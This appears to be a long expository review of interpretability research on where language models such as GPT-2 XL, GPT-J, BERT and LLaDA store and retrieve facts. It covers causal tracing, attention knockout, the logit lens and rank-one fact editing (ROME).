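If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, it should find the same layer when the prompt is reworded. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tried this with several wordings of two facts in GPT-2 XL. Their paper, *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, demonstrates a tool for inspecting and editing language models.

| Prompt | Peak layer, of 48 |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
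| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

If the tool counts layers from 0, each layer number should be one higher, but the spread is the same. The peaks for the Eiffel Tower cover eight layers. In another example, "Elon Musk was born in", the trace pointed to layer 7.

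Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in the clean run its hidden states at "Tower" are identical for the two prompts at every layer. Yet one prompt's peak is at layer 16 and the other's is at layer 20. If both peaks are at "Tower", the difference must come from how GPT-2 uses those states when it processes the later words, or from the random noise. In either case, the peak layer cannot be a fixed location for the fact.

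In the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the logit lens's top ten words at layers 3 and 2 of 48, long before the peaks. When Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared early, and they suspect a direct association between the two words. If they are right, the standard example of causal tracing contains two sources of information about the city, the landmark's name and a word that often occurs near "Seattle".

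These are a few hand-picked prompts, and Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need deeper investigation. They also note that the results usually fell in a similar region of the model. That fits the averages over 1,000 facts, which locate a broad region far more reliably than a single layer.

### Corrupting the relation

Meng and colleagues always corrupted the subject, so they traced how information about the subject reaches the answer. Two 2024 studies instead corrupted the words that express the relation, and both found important states elsewhere.

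In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The effect was concentrated at the last relation token, which is also the answer position in their prompts. It averaged 2.23% across layers there and at most 0.06% at any other kind of token. The active MLP sublayers ran from the early to the middle-late layers, extending higher than in the subject traces. The contrast between tokens was similar in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. In Llama-2, the average was only 0.06% at the last relation token and 0.01% to 0.02% elsewhere, which is weak evidence for the same pattern.

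Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on 1,207 statements. They link relations to higher MLP sublayers and to attention sublayers in the middle and upper layers. They also report strong effects in earlier layers at the corrupted relation tokens. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately.

These results are consistent with the early site, because relation tracing often cannot detect it. To corrupt the relation in "The Space Needle is in downtown", researchers add noise to "is in downtown". Noise affects only the states at and after the tokens it is added to, so the states at "Space Needle" are the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring them therefore has an indirect effect of exactly zero, however much the model relies on them. The effect can be nonzero only if some of the relation comes before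 the subject, as in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is".

An indirect effect therefore depends on what the researchers corrupted. Tracing finds states that carry information about the subject or the relation, depending on which one was corrupted. The last words of the prompt, at or near the answer position, often express the relation, so we would expect its traces to resemble the late site. This only partly supports the conclusion of Wei and colleagues, because it shows that the two kinds of information pass through different tokens but not which weights store them.

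Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine what builds up at the last relation token. For each relation, they collected 200 related words from Wikidata and measured what share of the lens's top 50 words were among them. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking MLP sublayers at that token lowered the final share much more than blocking attention did. MLP sublayers thus seem to promote objects of the right kind at the answer position, such as languages for a question about someone's mother tongue. This requires no knowledge of the individual subject. BERT's wrong answers in LAMA were likewise often of the right kind.

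### Other model families

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on GPT-J and on GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers and 20 billion parameters. Both models had an early site at the last subject token, where MLP sublayers played a large role, and attention again dominated at the answer position. But attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token than it did in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that models with fewer layers have to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two.

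Results vary more across a wider set of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly recalled facts per model. The DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen and LLaMA trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so they don't add a separate architecture.

In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the outputs of early MLP sublayers at the last subject token had large effects. In Qwen and the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, restoring the outputs of early attention sublayers also had notably large effects. Choe and colleagues conclude that the Qwen and DeepSeek models store many factual associations in early attention.

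Their version of the cut-off test doesn't support this. They selected the layers where each kind of sublayer's effects were most concentrated, replaced the outputs there with corrupted ones, and measured how much of the restored state's effect disappeared.

| Model | MLP cut off | Attention cut off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen, 1.5B | 84% | 0% |

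By this measure, attention matters more in GPT-2 XL than in the Qwen models, but MLP sublayers matter most in all of them. Choe and colleagues reply that the test underestimates attention's importance because information can bypass a blocked attention sublayer. It may, but then the model doesn't depend on that sublayer.

They then intervened more drastically, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. In the Qwen and Qwen-based models shown in the main comparison, zeroing early attention greatly lowered their score. This score is the share of the model's top 50 words that resemble words from Wikipedia passages retrieved for the subject, so it doesn't measure whether the model still gives the correct object. For the Space Needle, "tower" might count as well as "Seattle". The drop therefore shows that early attention helps the model produce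 words related to the subject, which would also be true if early attention served to assemble the subject's name from its tokens.

Models within a family also differ. Early attention made a significant contribution in GPT-2 Large when Choe and colleagues restored it. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration pointed to MLP sublayers, but blocking early attention lowered the score. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. If having fewer layers explained the reliance on early attention, we would expect small models to rely on it consistently, but they did not. Choe and colleagues explored differences in tokenization and architecture as possible causes but left the question open.

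The finding that MLP sublayers matter at the last subject token applies to other model families better than any particular layer number does. Even studies of the same model describe depth differently. Choe and colleagues call GPT-2 XL's important MLP sublayers early, whereas Meng and colleagues call them middle layers, though the strongest single state they found comes after layer 16 of 48.

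## How does a fact get from the subject to the answer, and why do BERT and GPT-2 seem to disagree?

Causal tracing found two places from which GPT-2 XL can recover an answer: the last subject token, about a third of the way up the network, and the answer position, near the top. Only attention moves information between tokens, so it must carry the fact from the first place to the second. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, therefore cut attention links and measured the effect on the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

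They describe recall in three steps. In subject enrichment, MLP sublayers in the lower layers add many associations to the hidden state at "Music", the last subject token. In relation propagation, attention brings information about ownership to the answer position, "by". In attribute extraction, attention in the upper layers draws "Apple" out of the enriched state and adds it at the answer position.

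### Cutting the links to the answer position

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work side by side. At the answer position, each head gives every token j in the prompt a weight and adds up information from the tokens in proportion:

weight(j) = exp(s(j) + M(j)) / [exp(s(1) + M(1)) + … + exp(s(T) + M(T))]

Here s(j) is the head's score for token j, T is the number of tokens, and M(j) is normally 0. Setting M(j) to −∞ makes the weight exactly 0, so the answer position receives no information directly from token j in that layer. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They applied it to nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

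Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this loss peaked in lower layers. So information about the relation reaches the answer position before information about the subject. When the answer position could attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the model usually still predicted the answer if that token was the last one. With any other token, the answer typically lost between 50% and 100% of its probability.

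Part of the 60% loss is unrelated to facts. GPT-like models do badly when the answer position can't attend to the prompt's first token, whatever it is, and many prompts begin with the subject. With the first token visible, blocking the subject caused a loss of at most 40%, and both peaks remained in the same order.

Knockout also blocks only the direct route. Information about the subject may still reach the answer through a relation word that received it in a lower layer, which is one reason to block several layers at once.

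### What builds up at the last subject token

To see what the subject's hidden state contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and counted how many of the top 50 tokens had something to do with the subject. For each subject they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, removed common words and very short tokens, and kept the rest as a list of candidate attributes. Then

attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that are on the subject's list) / 50

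The lists averaged about 1,150 tokens, roughly 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 random tokens would score about 2%. At the last subject token, the rate climbs with depth to nearly 50%. In the intermediate and upper layers, the rate is much higher at this token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the answer position. The average of the subject's starting vectors scores only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the increase comes from the layers.

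For "Iron Man", the lens at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL gives "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, it gives "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The enriched state seems to hold words related to the subject, some of which express facts about it.

Geva and colleagues then set the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This agrees with the causal traces in GPT-2 XL, but extends the important region down to the first MLP sublayers.

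In GPT-J, the first attention layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect in causal traces, so it was unclear whether they help store facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) tested this by holding the attention outputs at that token in their corrupted state while restoring hidden states there. This barely changed the effect of restoring the hidden states. The paper concludes that early attention probably puts together the pieces of the subject's name and isn't important for recall.

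It is less clear when enrichment happens than whether it happens. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the lens at layer 25 of 48 shows mostly "Jr", "Sr" and "era", and "hockey" and "NHL" appear only by layer 35. But causal tracing had its largest average effect at layer 16. The lens may detect the sport late because it reads early layers poorly, or the state at layer 16 may identify the player without yet encoding his sport. Zeroing MLP outputs can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that fails to identify Messier will also fail to produce "hockey" later.

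In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain enrichment at the level of single neurons. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. Five MLP layers from a pretrained model were enough to convert the tokens of an athlete's name into a linear representation of the sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of facts. But the team thought they had mostly failed to work out how those layers do it. Finding the layers that perform the lookup was easier, and it did not reveal a readable list of athletes inside them.

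### When the relation arrives

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. They used Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and prompts of the form "Given Ireland, the capital of this one is". They ran two sets of causal traces, one corrupting the subject and the other corrupting the relation. Restoring the last token's state from layers 1 to 4 did nothing in either set. States from layers 5 to 16 recovered only the effect of the relation, and states from layers 17 to 32 recovered the effects of both.

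If the states in the middle range represent the relation alone, moving one into another prompt should change the question without changing the country. Suppose the model is processing a question about the language of Ireland, and the states at its last token, up to some layer, come from a question about the capital of France. A state that carries only the relation should produce "Dublin", and one that also carries the subject should produce "Paris". Wang and colleagues ran this kind of swap for ten relations. The results for capitals, in percent, were:

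| Highest layer moved, of 32 | Capital of the prompt's own country | Capital of the other country |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 9–17 | 88.3 | 3.5 |
| 18–32 | 3.3 | 94.1 |

The other nine relations behaved the same way. In the range from 9 to 17, the model gave the predicted new answer in 82% to 91% of cases. That was not the answer to either original prompt.

The relation has a measurable effect from layer 5, but moving it works reliably only from layer 9, probably because the attention sublayers above a swap at layer 6 can still draw information from the original relation words and partly restore the original question. Blocking the relation words in any single layer of GPT-2 XL also made no noticeable difference, which suggests the relation arrives over several layers.

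The relation words need little processing before attention can use them. Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL's attention sublayers the non-subject tokens' states from earlier layers and checked how often attention still produced the answer. The rate was 0.05 with the starting vectors and 0.59 with the states after layer 1 of 48. Using earlier states for the subject lowered the rate by up to half, so the subject needs more processing.

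### How attention extracts the object

Geva and colleagues say an extraction event occurs in a layer when applying the model's output head to the attention sublayer's output at the answer position gives the final answer as the top token. They found at least one such event for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP sublayers met the same test for only 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J. The attention events occurred in the same upper layers where blocking the subject harmed predictions most.

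Blocking attention to the subject reduced the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it to 31.5%. When the answer position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4%, so those two states are enough for many prompts but not all. In the 30.2% of prompts that still had an extraction event without attention to the subject, information about the subject may have reached the answer position through the relation words, or the model may have predicted a common object for the relation regardless of the subject.

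At an extraction event, attention does more than copy the most prominent word from the subject's state. The logit lens ranked the correct answer about 1,000th on average in that state, but first in attention's output. A few very low ranks could account for this average, but it suggests that the answer is often missing from the 50 words used to calculate the attributes rate. A high attributes rate therefore shows that a state is rich in related words, but not that it contains the correct answer in a form the lens can read.

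Some of the associations seem to be stored in the attention heads themselves. Each head multiplies the states it reads by a matrix, and applying that matrix to the vocabulary shows which tokens the head would map to which others. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among some head's ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings came from 150 of the 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple". Another maps "van" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", which is how the model connects the theologian Philippus van Limborch with Amsterdam.

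In those cases, the head's weights also link "iPod" to "Apple", so it's misleading to say that the MLP sublayers store the fact and attention only retrieves it. The "van" mapping also shows that extraction can succeed because of a clue in the name, even if the model stores nothing about the person.

### Partial answers that add up

In the three-step account, the answer position uses the relation to pick the right attribute from the subject's state. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less selective process. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, using a small set of hand-written prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

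If the final normalization only rescales the residual stream, the score of a word w is the sum of what each component adds to it. For an attention head, this divides further by the token the head reads:

contribution of token j to word w = A(j) u(w)·Vh(j)

A(j) is the head's weight on token j, h(j) is the state it reads there, V is the head's matrix, and u(w) is the row for w in the output head. A head counts as a subject head for a relation if, on average, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens do. For a relation head, the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads fall in between.

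Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the question. One head in layer 23 of 32 specializes in basketball, and it boosts "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads boost many possible answers, such as a range of capitals, largely regardless of the subject. Replacing the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts did not lower performance on average. Mixed heads do the work of both subject and relation heads. MLP sublayers at the answer position also boost many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

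The following scores are invented, for "The capital of Ireland is".

| Contribution from | Dublin | Paris | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP sublayers | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Only the mixed heads rank "Dublin" first by themselves. The total still puts it clearly ahead, with a probability of 88% after softmax over these three words. This view easily explains wrong answers of the right kind. If the subject contributes little, the model is left with a list of plausible capitals. That would also fit BERT's wrong answers in LAMA, although Chughtai and colleagues did not examine BERT.

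The additive account also suggests why a model trained on "A is B" may fail at "B is A". Training strengthens the association that leads from A's hidden state to the output word B, which does not help the model produce A from B. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

Their evidence for additivity is better, but it has limits. They counted an answer as correct if it was in the model's top ten, and their method measures only each component's direct effect on the output, not its effect on later components. They briefly examined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found similar mechanisms, but in larger models the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject. The two accounts are compatible if we think of extraction as several heads adding evidence over several layers, with the relation influencing some of those heads.

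### Comparing BERT and GPT-2 at the same token

BERTnesia found that facts become readable mostly after layer 8 of 12 in BERT-base, and Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers. Both studies measured at the mask, which is BERT's answer position. The well-known result for GPT-2 XL, layer 16 of 48, comes from the last subject token. Layer 8 is 67% of the way through BERT-base and layer 16 is 33% of the way through GPT-2 XL, so the results seem to put facts in different halves of the network.

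However, GPT-2 XL's result is also late at the answer position. The strongest window of attention outputs there is centred on layer 33 of 48, a depth of 69%, and the heads that map subjects to answers are mostly in layers 24 to 45. Changing which token is measured moves the GPT-2 XL result by about as much as the gap between the two models. The match is partly luck, since BERT's 67% is where readability starts to climb and GPT-2 XL's 69% is the middle of a causal effect. But the effect of token choice is large enough to explain the gap even if both models store facts at the same relative depth.

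*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found the same division of labour for questions that have several correct answers. MLP sublayers mattered most at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late layers, while attention mattered most at the last token in the middle layers. The late MLP sublayers at the last token are the nearest counterpart to Dai and colleagues' neurons, so those neurons would help to promote an answer that attention has already delivered.

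The last subject token isn't always the best place to look, even in left-to-right models. When Choe and colleagues traced 100 prompts with single-token subjects, the causal effect rose on the word right after the subject in every model. They suggest that a one-token name leaves too little room to accumulate information. Studies that choose the token in advance could miss part of the early site for short names like "Ireland".

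The studies still differ in method. Wallat and colleagues measured what a trained head could decode, while Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients. When Meng and colleagues tried integrated gradients on GPT, the results were scattered and revealed neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP sublayers. So Dai and colleagues might have missed an early site in BERT even if they had scored neurons at every token.

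BERT also differs from GPT-2 XL in size, training task and the direction of its attention, any of which could affect where it stores facts.

### Models that fill masks and have both sites

Masked diffusion language models allow a closer comparison. Like BERT, they learn to restore hidden words from the context on both sides, but the share of hidden words varies during training, from almost none to all. They generate text by filling in a row of masks over several steps. LLaDA-8B (32 layers) and Dream-7B (28 layers) are open examples.

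In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) paired two masked diffusion models with left-to-right models of the same size and depth, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added noise to the subject, put eight masks after the prompt, and read the answer at the first mask. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, which relied mainly on MLP sublayers, and a late site at the answer position, which relied mainly on attention.

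The early site was weaker in the mask-filling models. Among the third of facts that each model was most confident about, restoration at the peak recovered 31% of the lost probability in LLaDA, compared with 86% in LLaMA, and 53% in Dream, compared with 77% in Qwen. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts with similar starting probabilities, so differences in confidence don't explain it. They conclude that recall in the mask-filling models is spread over more layers and tokens.

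They repeated the traces on three more pairs. The early MLP effect stayed within the subject's name each time, but in DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter model, it was strongest at the first subject token.

The results from these five models are not fully independent. Dream started from Qwen's weights, DiffuGPT-m from GPT-2 medium's, and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2's, so these three could have inherited the early site from left-to-right training. LLaDA is the best evidence that mask filling produces such a site by itself, because its developers trained it from scratch. LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA.

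Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, corrupted the subject by masking it. Masks are a normal input for these models, and using them avoids the oddities of random noise. In LLaDA, restoring the subject's states recovered 70% to 90% of the lost probability through most of the network, while restoring the state at the answer mask recovered almost nothing. This pattern reversed at about layers 26 to 29 of 32.

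On the same prompts, the layers where LLaDA's facts seem to appear depend on which token is measured. Measurements at the mask alone suggest the last fifth of the layers, while measurements at the subject alone suggest layers near the bottom, because restoring the subject's states in layers 1 to 9 recovered 94% of the lost probability.

Guo and colleagues' recovery rates for LLaDA are far higher than Park and Jo's. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues restored all of the subject's tokens together, whereas Park and Jo restored one at a time. If so, the fact reaches LLaDA's answer through the subject's whole name more than through its last token.

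LLaDA also differs from GPT-2 in what it looks up. Restoring only the attention output of layer 1 at the subject recovered about 24% of the lost probability. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation words in that layer, 84% of this effect remained, though this estimate has a sizeable margin of error. When the tokens could attend only within the subject's name, 21% remained. The MLP sublayers of layers 2 to 9 therefore work on a mixture of subject and relation, closer to "capital of Ireland" than to "Ireland".

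GPT-2 can't form such a mixture when the relation follows the subject, so its lower layers have to collect information that could serve any question about the subject. If BERT resembles LLaDA, its early site would hold information about the specific question being asked, and the three steps would overlap because the relation would reach the subject before enrichment instead of staying at the answer position.

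Gradients can find the early site in models of this type. Park and Jo scored whole MLP outputs, rather than single neurons, by multiplying each output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Averaged over many facts, the scores closely followed the causal traces across layers, with rank correlations of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. This makes it more plausible that Dai and colleagues missed an early site more because they looked only at the mask than because they used gradients.

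### The test that BERT still needs

LLaDA can't show where BERT recalls facts, because it has far more parameters than BERT-base and nearly three times as many layers, but a causal trace of BERT could. Researchers would take LAMA facts that BERT-base gets right, replace the subject with another of the same kind, and restore the original hidden states one at a time, at every token and after each of the 12 layers. A prompt of eight tokens has only 96 such states, so even a thousand facts would need little computing time. Restoring MLP and attention outputs separately would show which sublayers matter at each token.

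The two-site explanation predicts that the subject's states will recover the answer in the lower and middle layers, and that the mask's states will do so instead from around layer 8 of 12, where BERTnesia's curve turns upward. If the mask matters much earlier, or if MLP sublayers at the mask do the lookup, then the late results in BERT reflect a real difference from GPT-2. Running BERTnesia's decoding heads and Dai and colleagues' neuron search at the last subject token would complete the comparison. Each prompt should also appear with a different relation, to show whether BERT's state at "Ireland" already depends on the question.

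No one seems to have published such a trace of factual recall in BERT, though a small experiment would be easy to miss. For now, the two-site explanation of BERT's late layers is an inference from GPT-2 and LLaDA.

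## Is each fact stored in one layer?

Restoring the output of a single MLP sublayer in GPT-2 XL does almost nothing to recover a fact, so causal tracing points to a broad region of the model. Yet Meng and colleagues made the model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing one matrix in one layer. This is the best argument that a fact is stored locally, because if changing one matrix changes the fact, the fact would seem to be in that matrix.

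### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP sublayer, W, as a memory that returns a value v = Wk for each key k. The key is the pattern of activation across all the sublayer's neurons, whereas Geva, Schuster and colleagues gave each neuron its own key. To change the location the model gives for the Space Needle, ROME finds the Space Needle's key, chooses a new value for it, and alters W so that the key returns that value.

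For the key k\*, Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 short random texts, put the tower's name after each, and averaged the activations at the last subject token. For the value v\*, they searched for an output of the sublayer at this token that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. The new matrix then follows from a formula:

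Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions keys usually take, and using its inverse keeps that number small for typical keys. The update is called rank-one because the added matrix is a column multiplied by a row.

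To see what the formula does, suppose C is the identity matrix, W maps every landmark's key to zero, and earlier layers have already added 0.8 along the correct city's direction. The edit assigns the Space Needle's key a value of 2 along the "Paris" direction.

| Landmark | Key | From earlier layers | Added by the edited layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 0.8 along "Seattle" | 2.0 along "Paris" | Paris |
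| Smith Tower, also in Seattle | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 along "Seattle" | 1.2 along "Paris" | Paris |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | 0.8 along "Rome" | 0 | Rome |

The edit works for the Space Needle and leaves the result for the Colosseum unchanged, but it also changes the result for the Smith Tower, whose key is similar. It works even though this layer stored nothing about the Space Needle beforehand, and the component of 0.8 along the "Seattle" direction remains afterwards.

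Meng and colleagues tested ROME in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one, and applied the same test to reworded prompts. To detect side effects, they checked whether the old object stayed more probable than the new one for similar subjects of which the old object is true. The scores are percentages, and higher is better in every column.

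| | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Only ROME does well in all three columns. Editing the neurons that Dai and colleagues' method identifies is hardly better than making no edit, at least in GPT-2 XL.

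The test for success is lenient, since the new object only needs a higher probability than the old one. Its lead averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but 62.7 on reworded prompts. The edits also work in only one direction, so a statement that starts with Seattle and ends with its landmark needs a separate edit. Still, ROME changes more than one string of words. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

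Meng and colleagues then varied the layer and token they edited. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those at layer 18 of 48 carried over best to reworded prompts. In their causal traces, the window of MLP outputs with the strongest effect is also centred on layer 18. They took this match as evidence that they had found where GPT-2 XL stores facts. But both results are averages across facts, so they could match even if tracing a particular fact gave no indication of where to edit it.

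### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the largest effect at any token as the layer's tracing effect. They then used ROME to replace the fact at each of nine layers between 1 and 28, and measured

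rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false object. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability all the way to 1.

ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. But for many of the 652 facts, tracing effects peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should have worked less well for those facts, and the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer should have been positive. Instead it was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

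Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% on its own, the tracing effect explained 1.6% on its own, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The gap between these numbers exaggerates the case against tracing. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except layer 28. No attention sublayer follows the MLP sublayer of layer 28, so a change made there at the subject cannot reach the answer position. The difference between layer 28 and the other layers probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

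But the conclusion doesn't depend on this measure. For reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation, tracing alone 0.1%, and both together 30.3%. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with tracing effects taken only at the last subject token. Tracing was also no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, for which location should matter most.

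Replacing a fact might be the wrong test, since an edit can add a new answer without changing the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact by making the correct answer less likely. Knowing where a fact is stored should help most with erasing it. Yet when they used ROME to erase facts, the choice of layer explained 85.7% of the variation in results, and tracing effects added nothing significant.

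Tracing was most useful in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even in that task, adding the tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer predicted success better than tracing did across all five tasks and four editing methods.

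Later work supports the idea that a good layer for editing depends more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer and compared its best layer with a single layer used for all facts. On CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7% accuracy in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, while the best layer for each fact reached 100% in all three. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the single layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and the best layer for each fact reached 89.0%. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached 68.9%.

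Researchers have to find this single layer again for each model. Park and Jo tried every window of four neighbouring layers in each of their four models because the settings from earlier work didn't transfer reliably.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process speech as well as text, edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. It compared groups of layers and word positions, not individual facts, so its finding is close to the match between averages that Meng and colleagues reported and doesn't contradict the results of Hase and colleagues.

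### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added, as in the invented example. On this view, many layers could store a fact, even though only some do.

They admit that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input and a model's layers can't be swapped freely. Meng and colleagues had assumed nearly the opposite when they conjectured that any of the middle MLP sublayers could hold a given fact. Both papers cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, but Meng and colleagues cite it for the claim that reordering layers changes little, while the other paper cites it for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

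*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a more specific explanation. In GPT-2, an MLP sublayer's second matrix takes in four times as many numbers as it puts out, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. But the activations still differ from subject to subject along these dimensions. A small change to the matrix can connect one of them to the output, and the sublayer will then add "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. This only requires an input that identifies the tower, and the residual stream carries such information through much of the model.

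They demonstrated the effect with pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. When they replaced all of an MLP sublayer's activations for one landmark with those for the other, the model's scores for the two cities barely changed, so the sublayer contributed little to the choice between them. But when they searched for a single direction and replaced only the activation along it, they could often change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the silent part of that direction.

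ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to interventions of this kind in layers 20 to 35 of 48. Without the silent part, these interventions had almost no effect, with rewrite scores below 0.001. In a separate experiment on a grammatical task in a smaller model, Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after replacing the sublayer's weights with random numbers, so an edit can succeed even if training put nothing relevant in the matrix. Makelov and colleagues did not test their approximation of ROME on reworded prompts, though, so they may not have explained everything an edit does.

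An edit can even create an association that the model lacked. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and wrote such an association into one spare neuron. The target word rose from rank 578 to rank 1, and the model's loss on other text increased by only a quarter of one percent.

Oskin also found that a vector written before layer 2 of 12 keeps about a tenth of its direction by the time it reaches the output, while one written in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths. These differences between layers don't depend on the fact, which would help explain why the choice of layer matters more than tracing effects. Still, the GPT-J results showed that the last layer is a poor place to edit the subject.

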